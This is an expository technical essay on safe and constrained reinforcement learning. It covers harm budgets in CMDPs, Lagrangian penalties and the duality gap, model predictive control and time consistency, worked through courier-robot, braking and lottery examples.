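# Safe and constrained reinforcement learning: budgets on harm in robotics, dialogue, control and trading

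## Budgets on harm and decisions made in sequence

Constrained reinforcement learning trains software that acts many times in a row, such as software that runs a robot arm, a telephone dialogue system, a cooling plant or a trading desk. The software, called an agent, learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separately counted harm, called the cost, within a stated budget. A common argument for the method is that such agents need a form of constraint handling that one-shot optimisation cannot provide. One-shot optimisation makes a single choice, checks the constraint once and ignores later decisions. Whether this argument holds depends on what a sequence of decisions adds to the problem, which two small examples mostly show.

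Ordinary reinforcement learning has no separate measure of harm. The agent observes the current state (for a delivery robot, its position, speed and remaining charge), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. It isn't told which action was right, so it has to learn by trying. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. One complete run, such as a delivery round or a phone call, is an episode. The agent tries to maximize the total reward over the episode. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that acting for immediate reward can reduce access to future rewards and so lower the long-run total.

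The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action fix the odds of the next state and of the reward. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a cost to every step, a number for the harm done or risked there. Among all policies whose expected total cost is at most d, the budget, the agent must find the one with the highest expected total reward:

max over π of E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]  subject to  E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

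Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the last step, and E is the average over all the ways an episode can unfold. The budget limits the average cost over episodes, so any single episode can exceed it; stricter kinds of budget exist. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem with several costs, each with its own limit, and with a discount factor γ that reduces the weight of later rewards and costs. For episodes of limited length, γ can be 1, which gives the undiscounted sums above.

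The field takes its standard formalism from Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book about a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others under stated limits. One chapter covers the control of a single-server queue, so the "harm" can be as mild as a delay. The idea is older than the book, and *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Beutler and Ross from 1985 alongside Altman's. It also gives a reason for counting cost separately from reward. If an engineer simply subtracts a penalty for harm from the reward, a high enough reward can compensate for a high penalty.

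### Choosing once

One-shot optimisation suits a choice that no later decision depends on. When a robot picks up one box, its planner can score several grasps, discard those that would crush the carton, and use the best of the rest. When a language model answers one question, a program can draw several candidate replies, use a second network to score each for harmfulness, and return the most helpful reply whose score is under the limit. An investor setting a portfolio for one day can choose the share of each asset at the opening to maximise expected return while keeping the expected loss on a bad day under 2%, then hold the portfolio until the close. Any of these problems can involve hard mathematics and a good deal of uncertainty.

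That stops being true once the task repeats, because each decision affects the ones that follow. The arm's motors heat up as it picks boxes all shift. The reply leads to another question. The trader sends orders through the day, and its inventory, meaning what it has bought and not yet resold, limits what it can safely buy next.

### Ten deliveries

Suppose a courier robot makes ten deliveries in a round. On each it can take a shortcut across a busy car park, which saves some minutes and carries a 2% chance of harming someone. Its operator forbids any single action with more than a 5% chance of harm, so every shortcut is allowed. The robot takes all ten, which makes the expected number of harms 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 and the chance of at least one about 18%. Lowering the cap does not help, because all the shortcuts carry the same risk, so the cap either still allows all ten or, below 2%, allows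 none.

Suppose the operator drops the cap and wants every round to stay within a budget of 0.10. The robot can then take up to five shortcuts per round and has to choose which ones. Say each shortcut saves a whole number of minutes from 1 to 12, each equally likely, and that in one round the ten values are 3, 9, 1, 4, 12, 2, 7, 5, 10 and 6. The best five save 44 minutes, while the first five save 29. If the robot takes every shortcut that saves at least 4 minutes, it uses up its budget by the eighth delivery, misses the 10 and the 6, and saves 37. If it takes only those that save at least 8, it saves 31 and leaves two of its five shortcuts unused.

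The problem is difficult because the robot must accept or refuse each shortcut before it sees the next. If the operator knew all ten values at the start, there would be nothing to learn, because the operator could sort the list and take the top five. One-shot methods handle a limit on a sum well, since it is an ordinary constraint.

The robot can still choose well by reasoning backwards from the last delivery. Suppose the budget has room for one more shortcut. At the last delivery, the robot should use it whatever the gain. At the one before, it should use it only if the gain beats the 6.5 minutes it can expect from waiting, which means a gain of 7 minutes or more. With two deliveries still to come, waiting is worth 8 minutes on average, because the robot can skip a poor shortcut and still take the final one. With three to come, it is worth about 8.8. Whether to take a shortcut therefore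 depends on the remaining budget and the number of deliveries left, as well as on the shortcut's gain.

All this assumes that the budget must hold in every round. The CMDP formula requires it to hold only on average, so a round with four shortcuts can offset a round with six. The fixed rule "take anything worth 7 minutes or more" then meets the budget exactly, since half of all shortcuts qualify. The robot can follow this rule without tracking how much of the budget it has used, but setting the threshold requires the odds of each gain, which are given in this example but not in most real tasks.

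### Room to brake

In the deliveries, the risk comes at the moment of the action. Driving can be worse, because a decision that seems harmless when the driver makes it can cause harm later.

A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a narrow road, with a stationary lorry 38 metres ahead. Its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), the speed squared over twice the maximum deceleration, or about 14 metres. The car now speeds up for one second, at 4 metres per second squared. The harm counted for that second is zero. But the car is now doing 19 metres per second and has covered 17 of the 38 metres, so it needs 22.6 metres to stop and has only 21. Even with full braking, it hits the lorry at about 5 metres per second. If it had held its speed, it would have had 23 metres left and needed 14.

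A safety check on single actions can allow a car to accelerate even if no action will pass the check one second later. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) divides states into three kinds. Unsafe states are those people have declared harmful. Irrecoverable states are not yet harmful but lead to harm whatever the agent does. In safe states, the agent always has an action that keeps it safe. In the paper's example, a car at 80 km/h is in an irrecoverable state if the kerb is one metre away and in a safe state if it has a kilometre to spare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses nearly the same definition but also assumes that an irrecoverable state leads to harm within some fixed number of steps, so a planner that looks that far ahead can avoid harm. Sue and colleagues do not make this assumption.

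*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set from the feasible set. The safe set contains every state that breaks no constraint now. The feasible set contains the states from which a particular policy will never break one, so it changes with the policy. At 38 metres and the same speed, the car is in the feasible set of a driver who is about to brake but not in that of a driver who is about to accelerate.

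An engineer who knows the physics can write a check on the current step that accounts for later ones. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) does this for a car following another. At every step, the gap between them, plus the leader's stopping distance and minus the follower's, must stay above a minimum. Under some worst-case assumptions about how the cars brake, the follower can then always avoid a collision. The check still depends on sequential reasoning, but someone could do that reasoning beforehand because braking, unlike a caller's patience, follows a one-line formula.

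### What a sequence adds

One-shot methods, which choose everything in advance, can handle costs that add up by constraining their sum. They can also handle harm that comes late, if the future is predictable. For example, a planner can choose a car's speed for the next ten seconds all at once and reject any plan that ends in a collision with a lorry. Information that arrives along the way is harder to handle, because the best thing to choose in advance is then a policy, which specifies what to do given whatever information might arrive, rather than a fixed list of actions.

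Even so, choosing a policy can be a one-shot problem. For the ten deliveries, a complete policy is a table with at most 10 × 6 × 12 = 720 entries, one for each combination of delivery number, shortcuts left and minutes on offer. A program given the odds can fill in the table before the robot leaves the depot. Any fully known sequential problem can be turned into one large one-shot problem in a similar way, though the table may be far too large to write down. Training a language model on single replies involves no later turns, and constrained training there also has a one-shot solution. The argument for learning in sequence is strongest when decisions affect one another and nobody knows the odds.

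### What counts as cost

Every field uses the same formula but sets its own value of c, and much depends on who chooses that value and how. For robots, the limit is often on torque, the twisting force at a joint, or on collisions. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that exceeding a torque limit even once can damage hardware irreversibly, so an average over episodes is a poor fit. An average is more natural where harm accumulates. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name robot-motion planning and resource allocation as tasks where it makes sense to count cost over the whole trajectory.

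Driving studies tend to set budgets on proxies for crashes. In Carrara and colleagues' simulation, the agent may overtake slow traffic by using the oncoming lane, and each step there costs 1/H, where H is the length of the episode. The budget is therefore the share of time the car may spend in that lane. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts closeness to other vehicles, because collisions are too rare in short simulations to measure a change in safety. That choice is sensible, but keeping within a budget on closeness does not guarantee keeping within a budget on crashes.

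In dialogue, the cost may be a harmful reply, as scored by a cost model (a network trained on human judgements), or a user giving up. Carrara and colleagues simulate a telephone service that fills in a form, such as the area, price range and cuisine for a restaurant booking. The system can ask the caller to speak, which risks mishearing, or to answer on the keypad, which produces no errors but annoys people. The cost is the caller hanging up. *DEUS* (2021), a method for estimating user satisfaction, treats patience as a budget that every turn reduces, even a good one, and a dialogue fails when the patience runs out. The user's patience determines d, so an engineer cannot set it, and the system can only estimate it from how past conversations ended.

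A controller's budget typically limits delays or how often a physical quantity leaves its permitted range. A trading agent's budget limits losses, or the inventory that exposes it to loss. People have to judge how large these budgets should be, and can easily set them too high or too low. Gu and colleagues warn that a loose limit may not keep the agent safe, and that a limit of zero may ruin its performance.

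Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such agents need sequential constraint handling. Theorems establish what a budget can do when their assumptions hold. Simulations supply most of the numbers, since a simulated robot can crash ten thousand times without damage, but they count only the harm the programmer specified. Gu and colleagues judged in 2022 that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations that took no account of safety. Tests on physical robots include friction, wear and faulty sensors, but usually involve far fewer trials. Language-model experiments depend on how the cost model scores harm, and tests of trading agents on past prices leave out how the market would have reacted to the agent's own orders. In deployed systems the consequences are real, but it is hard to get a fair comparison with the same system without its constraint.

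## Theory: what a budget does that a penalty or a one-shot optimiser does not

As with the ten deliveries, a sequential problem with known odds can be rewritten as one large one-shot problem. For a constrained MDP, that problem is a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Ordinary software solves such programmes without trial runs or learning.

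### Choosing visits instead of actions

The solver's variables are visits. For each state s and action a, x(s,a) is the expected number of times per episode that the agent is in s and takes a, with later visits counting for less if there is a discount factor γ. Together these numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. Total reward is then the number of visits times the reward per visit, added up over all states and actions, and total cost works the same way:

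maximise over x ≥ 0:  Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to the budget:  Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d

and, for every state s:  Σₐ x(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′)

The last line gives the flow constraints, which keep the visits physically possible. ρ(s) is the chance that an episode starts in s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the chance that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Suppose γ is 1 and a robot starts in a corridor in 10% of episodes, arrives there from the depot 0.6 times per episode and arrives from the lift 0.3 times. Its visits to the corridor, summed over all actions, must then equal 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1. Kushwaha and colleagues multiply the visits by 1 − γ so that the whole occupancy measure adds up to 1, and the budget must then be multiplied by 1 − γ too.

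Dividing x(s,a) by the total visits to s gives the policy's probability of choosing a in that state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, proves that any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward and expected cost.

For the courier robot with ten deliveries and a budget that must hold on average, the programme has 240 variables, one for each combination of delivery, possible gain (twelve values) and choice to take or refuse the shortcut. A budget of 0.10 allows five shortcuts on average. The solution is to take every shortcut worth 7 minutes or more, which saves an average of 47.5 minutes per round. Picking five deliveries before the gains are known would save an average of 32.5 minutes. Both are one-shot optimisation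 and could run on the same software, so the extra 15 minutes come from choosing a policy instead of a fixed list of actions.

The best policy often has to choose actions at random. Engineers may not want that, since a car or a website that decides by chance is hard to explain and to hold to account, as the blog post notes. But if the policy must be deterministic, even finding out whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as problems grow. The proof turns a road map into a constrained MDP. Each town is a state, each road is an action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home town. A tour that visits all N towns once and returns home earns 1/(1 − γᴺ) in total, and no other deterministic route earns exactly that. An upper and a lower constraint fix the total at this value, so any deterministic policy that meets both solves the Hamiltonian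 cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

The linear programme has two larger weaknesses. First, the flow constraints contain P, so an engineer who does not know how often a wheel slips on a wet floor cannot write them down. Second, there is one such constraint for every state, and a robot arm with seven joints, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, has 10¹⁴ states, before counting actions. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore value the programme for showing that constrained MDPs have computable optimal solutions, and as a basis for some planning algorithms, but do not recommend it for large problems. People turn to learning when P is unknown or there are too many states.

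### A price on harm

A learning agent has only samples of what happens when it acts. Most methods therefore turn the budget into a price, using the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[total reward] − λ ( E[total cost] − d )

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the amount of reward the agent gives up for each unit of cost. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc at each step, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm applies. During training, an algorithm usually raises λ while the agent's cost is over budget and lowers it while the cost is under budget.

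In the delivery example, if the budget is cut from 0.10 to 0.08, the agent can take an average of four shortcuts per round. Taking every shortcut that saves at least 8 minutes would use 4.17, slightly over the budget, while taking only those that save at least 9 would use 3.33. The best policy takes all the shortcuts that save 9 minutes or more and four-fifths of those that save 8, for a total saving of 40.3 minutes. The matching penalty is 8 minutes per shortcut. At that penalty, the agent does equally well whether it takes or skips an 8-minute shortcut, so it has no reason to take exactly four in five. A slightly lower penalty makes it take all of them and exceed the budget, and a slightly higher one makes it skip them all and save only 35 minutes.

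With fewer actions to choose from, the problem is worse. Suppose an agent makes a single choice. "Fast" earns 1 and costs 1, "slow" earns 0 and costs 0, and the budget is 0.5. If p is the probability of going fast, the Lagrangian is

p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ

The agent does best by always going fast when λ is below 1, which uses twice its budget, and by always going slow when λ is above 1, which earns nothing. At λ = 1 the term with p vanishes, and every policy scores 0.5. The best policy within the budget is to go fast half the time, but no value of λ makes it the only optimum.

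This example involves a single choice, so a one-shot optimiser can solve it by choosing p directly under the constraint p ≤ 0.5. Evidence that a budget does more than a penalty is therefore not evidence that a sequential problem needs more than one-shot optimisation, and vice versa. Repeating the choice can even help, because the agent can then alternate between fast and slow instead of randomising.

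*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a very similar example to criticise different methods. Its budget is also 0.5, and the best policy again takes two actions with equal probability, giving an expected cost and an expected reward of 0.5 each. A conventional shield, which blocks any action it classes as unsafe, would remove the riskier action. A method that gives the agent its remaining budget and forbids overspending would also miss the mixture, because the risky path on its own costs more than 0.5. *PROSH* concludes that the agent must reason about expectations. That follows if the operator cares about the average cost, but if no single episode may cost more than 0.5, blocking the riskier action is correct.

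### The dispute over penalties

If some fixed penalty weight always had the same effect as the budget, an engineer could find that weight once, subtract the weighted penalty from the reward and drop the constraint. Much of the theory concerns the extent to which this works.

For each λ, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. g(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the budget, because a policy that keeps to the budget incurs no net penalty. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises g, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best constrained reward. In the fast-or-slow example, g(λ) is 1 − 0.5λ up to λ = 1 and 0.5λ beyond it. Its minimum is 0.5, which is also the reward of the best policy within the budget, so the gap is zero. If the agent is not allowed to randomise, its best option within the budget is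 to go slow for a reward of 0, and the gap is 0.5.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero in general, including for continuous states and actions. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit, a requirement known as Slater's condition. When costs cannot be negative, no policy can stay strictly within a budget of zero, so the theorem as stated does not cover a ban on all harm.

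The zero duality gap is surprising because zero gaps normally occur in concave problems, and expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof averages the occupancy measures of two policies, for example the best policy for a budget of 0.2 and the best policy for a budget of 0.6. Some policy has exactly this averaged measure, so it earns the average of the two rewards at an expected cost of at most 0.4. The curve of best reward against budget therefore never falls below the straight line between any two of its points, and a standard duality theorem then gives the zero gap.

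Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalties and budgets give the same set of trade-offs, but they recommend stating the budget because it is hard to guess which penalty weight will produce a given level of harm. They also extend the theorem to neural networks. If the network can come within a distance ε of any policy, the duality gap is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ), so with γ at 0.99 a policy error of 0.001 can be magnified a hundredfold. In a simulated grid with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the gap nearly disappeared when they computed the best path exactly for each penalty weight. It shrank more slowly when they used a single learning step instead, and it grew when they made the policy coarser.

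The paper acknowledges that many networks in use can't come close to every policy, because they output only an average action and perhaps some noise around it. For example, a car controller that outputs one speed plus noise can't represent "half the time 30, half the time 90", because its noise would mostly produce speeds near 60. The convergence theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm nearly solves the penalised problem for each penalty weight λ. It shows that the value g(λ) converges, but not that the final policy is good.

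Two years later, in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers argued against relying on penalties (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They consider an agent that patrols two regions, R₁ and R₂, with a third place, R₀, between them. From R₀ it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible in R₀. A policy that flips a fair coin at every step spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

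If fixed weights replace the two requirements, no choice of weights leads the agent to patrol. Each step in R₀ now earns a reward of 1, each step in R₁ earns λ₁ and each step in R₂ earns λ₂. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ whenever it can and spends half its time there. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent settles in R₁ for good, and the same goes for λ₂ and R₂. If both weights are 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including those that fail the requirements.

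The two papers agree on the mathematics. With the right penalty weights, the best constrained policy is always among the policies that maximise the penalised reward, as a zero duality gap implies. But there may be infinitely many such policies, and the others may break the constraint or leave some of the budget unused. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, but only random play can't be exploited if the opponent changes strategy. Similarly, the agent needs a policy that remains best after somebody readjusts the penalty weights.

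Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP often has only randomised ones. When all the optimal policies are randomised, the penalised problem must have ties. If a single policy is best at the right penalty weight, a fixed penalty is enough. The damage from a tie varies a great deal. In the courier's case, using the nearest weight that keeps within the budget loses 5 of 40 minutes, whereas the fast-or-slow agent loses everything it could have earned. A penalty is a better substitute for a budget when actions can be varied more finely, but someone still has to find the weight.

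Their remedy is to keep adjusting the multipliers and let the agent observe them. During training, the agent learns what to do in every state at every combination of multipliers, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a few extra inputs. After training, the multipliers keep changing while the agent works. If it has spent too little time in R₁, λ₁ rises until the agent goes there and stays, and then λ₁ falls again. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind. The agent is not following an optimal policy at any moment, but its behaviour over time meets the requirements with probability one, and its average reward comes within a small margin of the optimum, proportional to the step size of the multiplier. In a simulation that required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

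That guarantee applies to the long run and does not limit how far the agent may stray in the first hundred steps, so it offers little to a courier with ten deliveries. An alternative is to average all the policies that appeared during training, but averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour, and storing every network is impractical. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record of the constraint to the state. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues put an infinite penalty on overspending. The 2026 method uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to limit both the reward lost and the total violation over time.

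The zero duality gap depends on there being a single set of transition probabilities, even if the agent has yet to learn them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that must stay within budget under the worst probabilities in a given range. In its worked example, the gap is above zero and closes only when the range narrows to a single value. The worst probabilities for the reward may differ from the worst for the cost, so averaging how often two policies visit each state and action no longer averages both their total reward and their total cost. An operator who wants a guarantee under an uncertain model therefore loses the theorem that justifies replacing a budget with a penalty, even when no policies tie.

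### What a single reward can express

Replacing the fixed weighted sum of r and c with a cleverer reward does not solve the problem, at least if the reward depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) show this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, where they define a task as a ranking of all policies. In the constrained task, policies that meet the threshold are ordered by reward and rank above those that miss it, which are ordered by how close they come. A single reward can reproduce a ranking built from several rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. The constrained ranking satisfies this condition only in a few degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

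In the fast-or-slow example, the value of going fast with probability p is a straight line in p under any single reward, so it can only rise, fall or stay flat throughout as p increases. The constrained ranking rises up to p = 0.5 and then places every policy with a higher p below all those within the budget, so no single reward can produce it.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just make the right one optimal, because training on hard problems rarely finds the optimal policy. They grant that the weaker requirement would make the problem trivial for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, since some reward makes any such policy optimal. That result is less useful under a budget, where the best policy is often randomised. An engineer would also need to know the policy already to write a reward that favours it.

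*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a goal can be expressed as a reward, computed from the latest observation and action, if and only if it satisfies five axioms of rational preference. Constrained MDPs can break two of them, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, mixing both with the same third option C leaves the order unchanged. The paper uses a different example, but the fast-or-slow agent breaks this axiom too. Always going slow beats always going fast, which is over budget. If each is mixed equally with going slow, the order reverses, because half fast and half slow is within budget and earns more than always going slow. Continuity requires that some mixture of the best and worst of three options be exactly as good as the middle one. No mixture of the best policy, half fast and half slow,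 with always going fast is exactly as good as always going slow. The best policy is already at the budget's limit, so adding any further chance of going fast makes it forbidden.

Independence and continuity are among the classical conditions for expected utility, so these violations mean that even a reward that depended on the agent's entire history could not reproduce an expected budget. The budget limits an average across histories, whereas a reward scores each history separately. In an example from the 2020 blog post, an agent that starts on the left can stay or make a move to the right that counts against the budget, and each start on the right earns a credit that offsets one such move. If every episode starts on the left, the agent is never allowed to move. If a quarter of episodes start on the right, it is allowed to move in a third of the others. Its best behaviour on the left therefore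 depends on how often episodes start on the right.

It is debatable whether this counts against rewards or against budgets. Someone who thinks rationality requires independence could say that an operator with an expected budget has incoherent preferences and should penalise harm instead. Bowling and colleagues say that constrained MDPs sometimes don't fit their notion of a goal, but not that the notion should be revised. However, a limit on a fleet's total emissions has the same structure, and few people would call it irrational.

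*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of problems, including constrained MDPs, cannot be formulated with a stationary reward, meaning one that stays the same over time. This result does not apply to the moving multipliers of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, because they keep changing the reward.

### Planning again at every step

Model predictive control, or MPC, lies between choosing once and following a learned policy. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the next few seconds or hours, solves for the best sequence of actions over that period, and carries out only the first. It then observes the result and solves again. Each solution is a one-shot optimisation with constraints. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) treats MPC and reinforcement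 learning as two approximate ways to solve the same MDPs. MPC suits systems with a good model but few measurements, while reinforcement learning suits those with plentiful training data.

Replanning takes in new information, but a finite plan can still lead to a state where harm just beyond the plan's end is unavoidable. In the earlier example, a car is doing 15 metres per second, 38 metres from a stationary lorry. A controller that plans one second ahead predicts no collision within that second, so it may accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. A second later, even full braking can no longer prevent the crash, but the controller still finds plans with no collision in the next second. It runs out of such plans only after another second.

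Control engineers prevent this by proving recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. A common method is to let the controller consider only plans that end in a state from which a known manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt and remaining there, is safe for ever. In the example, the car must have at least its stopping distance left at the end of the second. This rules out accelerating at 4 but allows anything up to about 3.4. One second later, the controller can follow the rest of its old plan and then the safe manoeuvre, so at least one acceptable plan remains.

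Budgets on total cost need the same kind of guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent an allowance of expected cost for the rest of the episode and require that some policy from the current state can stay within it, at least approximately. Without that requirement, the agent could reach a state from which even the most cautious policy would exceed the allowance.

Reiter and colleagues stress that MPC guarantees its constraints only with respect to its model. The controller above assumes that the brakes slow the car at 8 m/s². On a wet road where they slow it at only 5 m/s², a car that has just accelerated at 3.4 m/s² needs 34 metres to stop but has only 21. A cautious engineer would plan for the worst road, but the car would then drive more slowly on every other road.

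Apart from safety, a simple MPC controller also loses performance because it plans a fixed list of actions, as though it would learn nothing on the way. In the courier example, the robot has one shortcut left in its budget and two deliveries to make after the present one. The controller forecasts that a shortcut on either later delivery would save 6.5 minutes, so it uses the shortcut now to save 7. Waiting would save 8 minutes on average, because the robot could skip a small saving at the next delivery and still use the shortcut on the final one. The controller undervalues this chance to choose later, even though it replans at every step. One remedy is to add to the end of the plan an estimate, learned by reinforcement learning, of what the remaining situation is worth. Reiter and colleagues survey such hybrids, along with others in which MPC acts as a teacher for a learning agent or forms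 part of its policy.

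## Theory: budgets on average, budgets that run down, and limits at every step

The linear programme and the Lagrangian both apply the budget to the average episode, so a single episode can exceed it. Suppose a policy does 1.01 units of harm in 99% of episodes and none in the rest. Its average harm is 0.9999, so it meets a budget of 1 on average but exceeds it in almost every episode. In *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017) point out that a plan for agents that share a resource can meet a limit in expectation without any guarantee on the probability of breaking it.

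A budget on average cost limits how often costs can far exceed it, as long as costs are never negative. At most a tenth of episodes can have costs of ten times the budget or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average over the budget.

### A limit that bad luck uses up

An average budget can also lead to odd decisions. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) retells an example that Haviv published in 1996. A process starts in state x. With probability 0.5 it enters a group of states that it never leaves, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent makes its only decision. Action a leads to a group of states where the agent earns $10 per step, and action b to one where it earns $20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in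 bad states must not exceed 0.125.

At y, action b looks like the obvious choice, since it pays twice as much and 0.1 is below the limit. But the limit applies from x, and from there b gives

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15

which is too high. The unlucky branch already accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the 0.125, so 0.025 remains for the other branch. As the process reaches y only half the time, the limit at y works out at 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05. Action a fits within that and b doesn't. Had the process started at y, with the same limit of 0.125, the agent should have chosen b.

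This can't happen in an MDP without constraints because, by Bellman's principle, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it later reaches. Economists and control theorists call a plan with the corresponding property time consistent. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) defines this to mean that the decisions planned at the start remain optimal when the planner solves the problem again at a later step. In Haviv's example, a planner who solves the problem again at y and still uses 0.125 will switch from a to b. If the planner does so every time, the average rises to 0.15.

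Chong and colleagues prove that a version of Bellman's principle still holds. The policy that is optimal from x remains optimal at every state it can reach, provided that the limit there is what remains after accounting for the other branches' shares. The Lagrange multiplier is the same in all these states. Chong and colleagues don't think this will satisfy Haviv, because an agent at y knows it has escaped the unlucky branch, yet the bad states in that branch still determine what it may do.

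### Rare states and the lottery

The leftover limit can also be far too loose. In a second example from Chong and colleagues, a person may be broke for at most 30% of the time on average. Someone who loses the lottery is broke 20% of the time, or 40% after buying a yacht. Someone who wins can save the money or squander it. Suppose the chance of winning is 0.01 and a winner who squanders the money is broke all the time. The average is then

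0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208

which is comfortably within the limit. The formula for the leftover limit gives the winner 10.2, or 1,020% of the time, so nothing the winner does can break it. Winning the money isn't what makes the squandering acceptable. Winners are simply so rare that they barely affect the average. By the same arithmetic, a delivery robot that nearly always drives through empty corridors could drive recklessly on the one day a school class visits.

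Whether an optimal policy exploits this depends on the rewards. In the version Chow and Pavone use, squandering is worth 50 and saving 30, while a loser gets 20 with a yacht and 10 without. A winner who saves goes broke 5% of the time, so squandering gains 20 for 0.95 of extra harm, or about 21 per unit of harm. A yacht gains the loser 10 for 0.2 of extra harm, or 50 per unit. If the policy may randomise, the winner should therefore save and the spare budget should go to the losers, who buy the yacht about half the time. Squandering becomes optimal only if the policy has to be deterministic or if squandering gains the winner more than 47.5. An optimal policy uses an average budget in the states where each unit of harm brings the most reward, whether or not those states are rare.

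Chow and Pavone try to restore time consistency by giving each possible next state its own limit. These limits can differ as long as they average out to the present one. When the chance of winning is 10%, they present saving in both cases as the optimal plan, with a value of 12, but their equations allow a plan with a value of 14. In that plan, the winner gets a limit of 1 and squanders, and the loser gets a limit of 0.2. The average limit, weighted by probability, is 0.28. This plan is also time consistent, because nobody who keeps to the assigned limits would want to change it later, so time consistency doesn't guarantee that the assigned limits are sensible.

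Haviv proposed requiring every possible path, rather than the average, to meet the limit. That stops the lottery winner from squandering, but in his example it leaves no acceptable policy, because half the paths lead to the branch with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues reply that a constraint should cover only the consequences of decisions. They would put a separate limit of 0.125 on each of the two groups of states that can follow y and none on the unlucky branch, which the agent at y can't influence. Action b is then acceptable whether the process starts at x or at y. In the lottery example, a separate limit on each outcome also stops the winner from squandering.

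This is convincing when the limit expresses what counts as a reasonable risk in a given situation. But the overall average in Haviv's example is then 0.15, and an operator who has to limit a total, such as a fleet's emissions, would want the lucky vehicles to make up for the unlucky ones. Boutilier and Lu (2016), in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, consider an average budget suitable when a policy runs many times and what one run leaves unspent can serve another. This holds for advertising money but not for a robot's collisions with people, because driving carefully one day doesn't make it acceptable to hit someone the next.

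### The remaining budget as part of the state

Boutilier and Lu want an advertiser to be able to see what a larger or smaller budget would buy. They therefore solve the problem for every possible budget at once, and the policy takes the available budget as an input alongside the user's state. If an action costs c and leads to state j with probability pⱼ, the agent assigns each such state a budget bⱼ so that

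c + Σ pⱼ bⱼ ≤ b

Suppose the advertiser has 3 units to spend on each user and shows an advertisement that costs 1, leaving 2. If a quarter of users become interested, the advertiser can set aside 8 units for each interested user and none for the others, because 0.25 × 8 = 2. The budget for a single user can therefore grow when that user becomes interested, which is fine if the advertiser has thousands of users and only needs to stay within budget on average.

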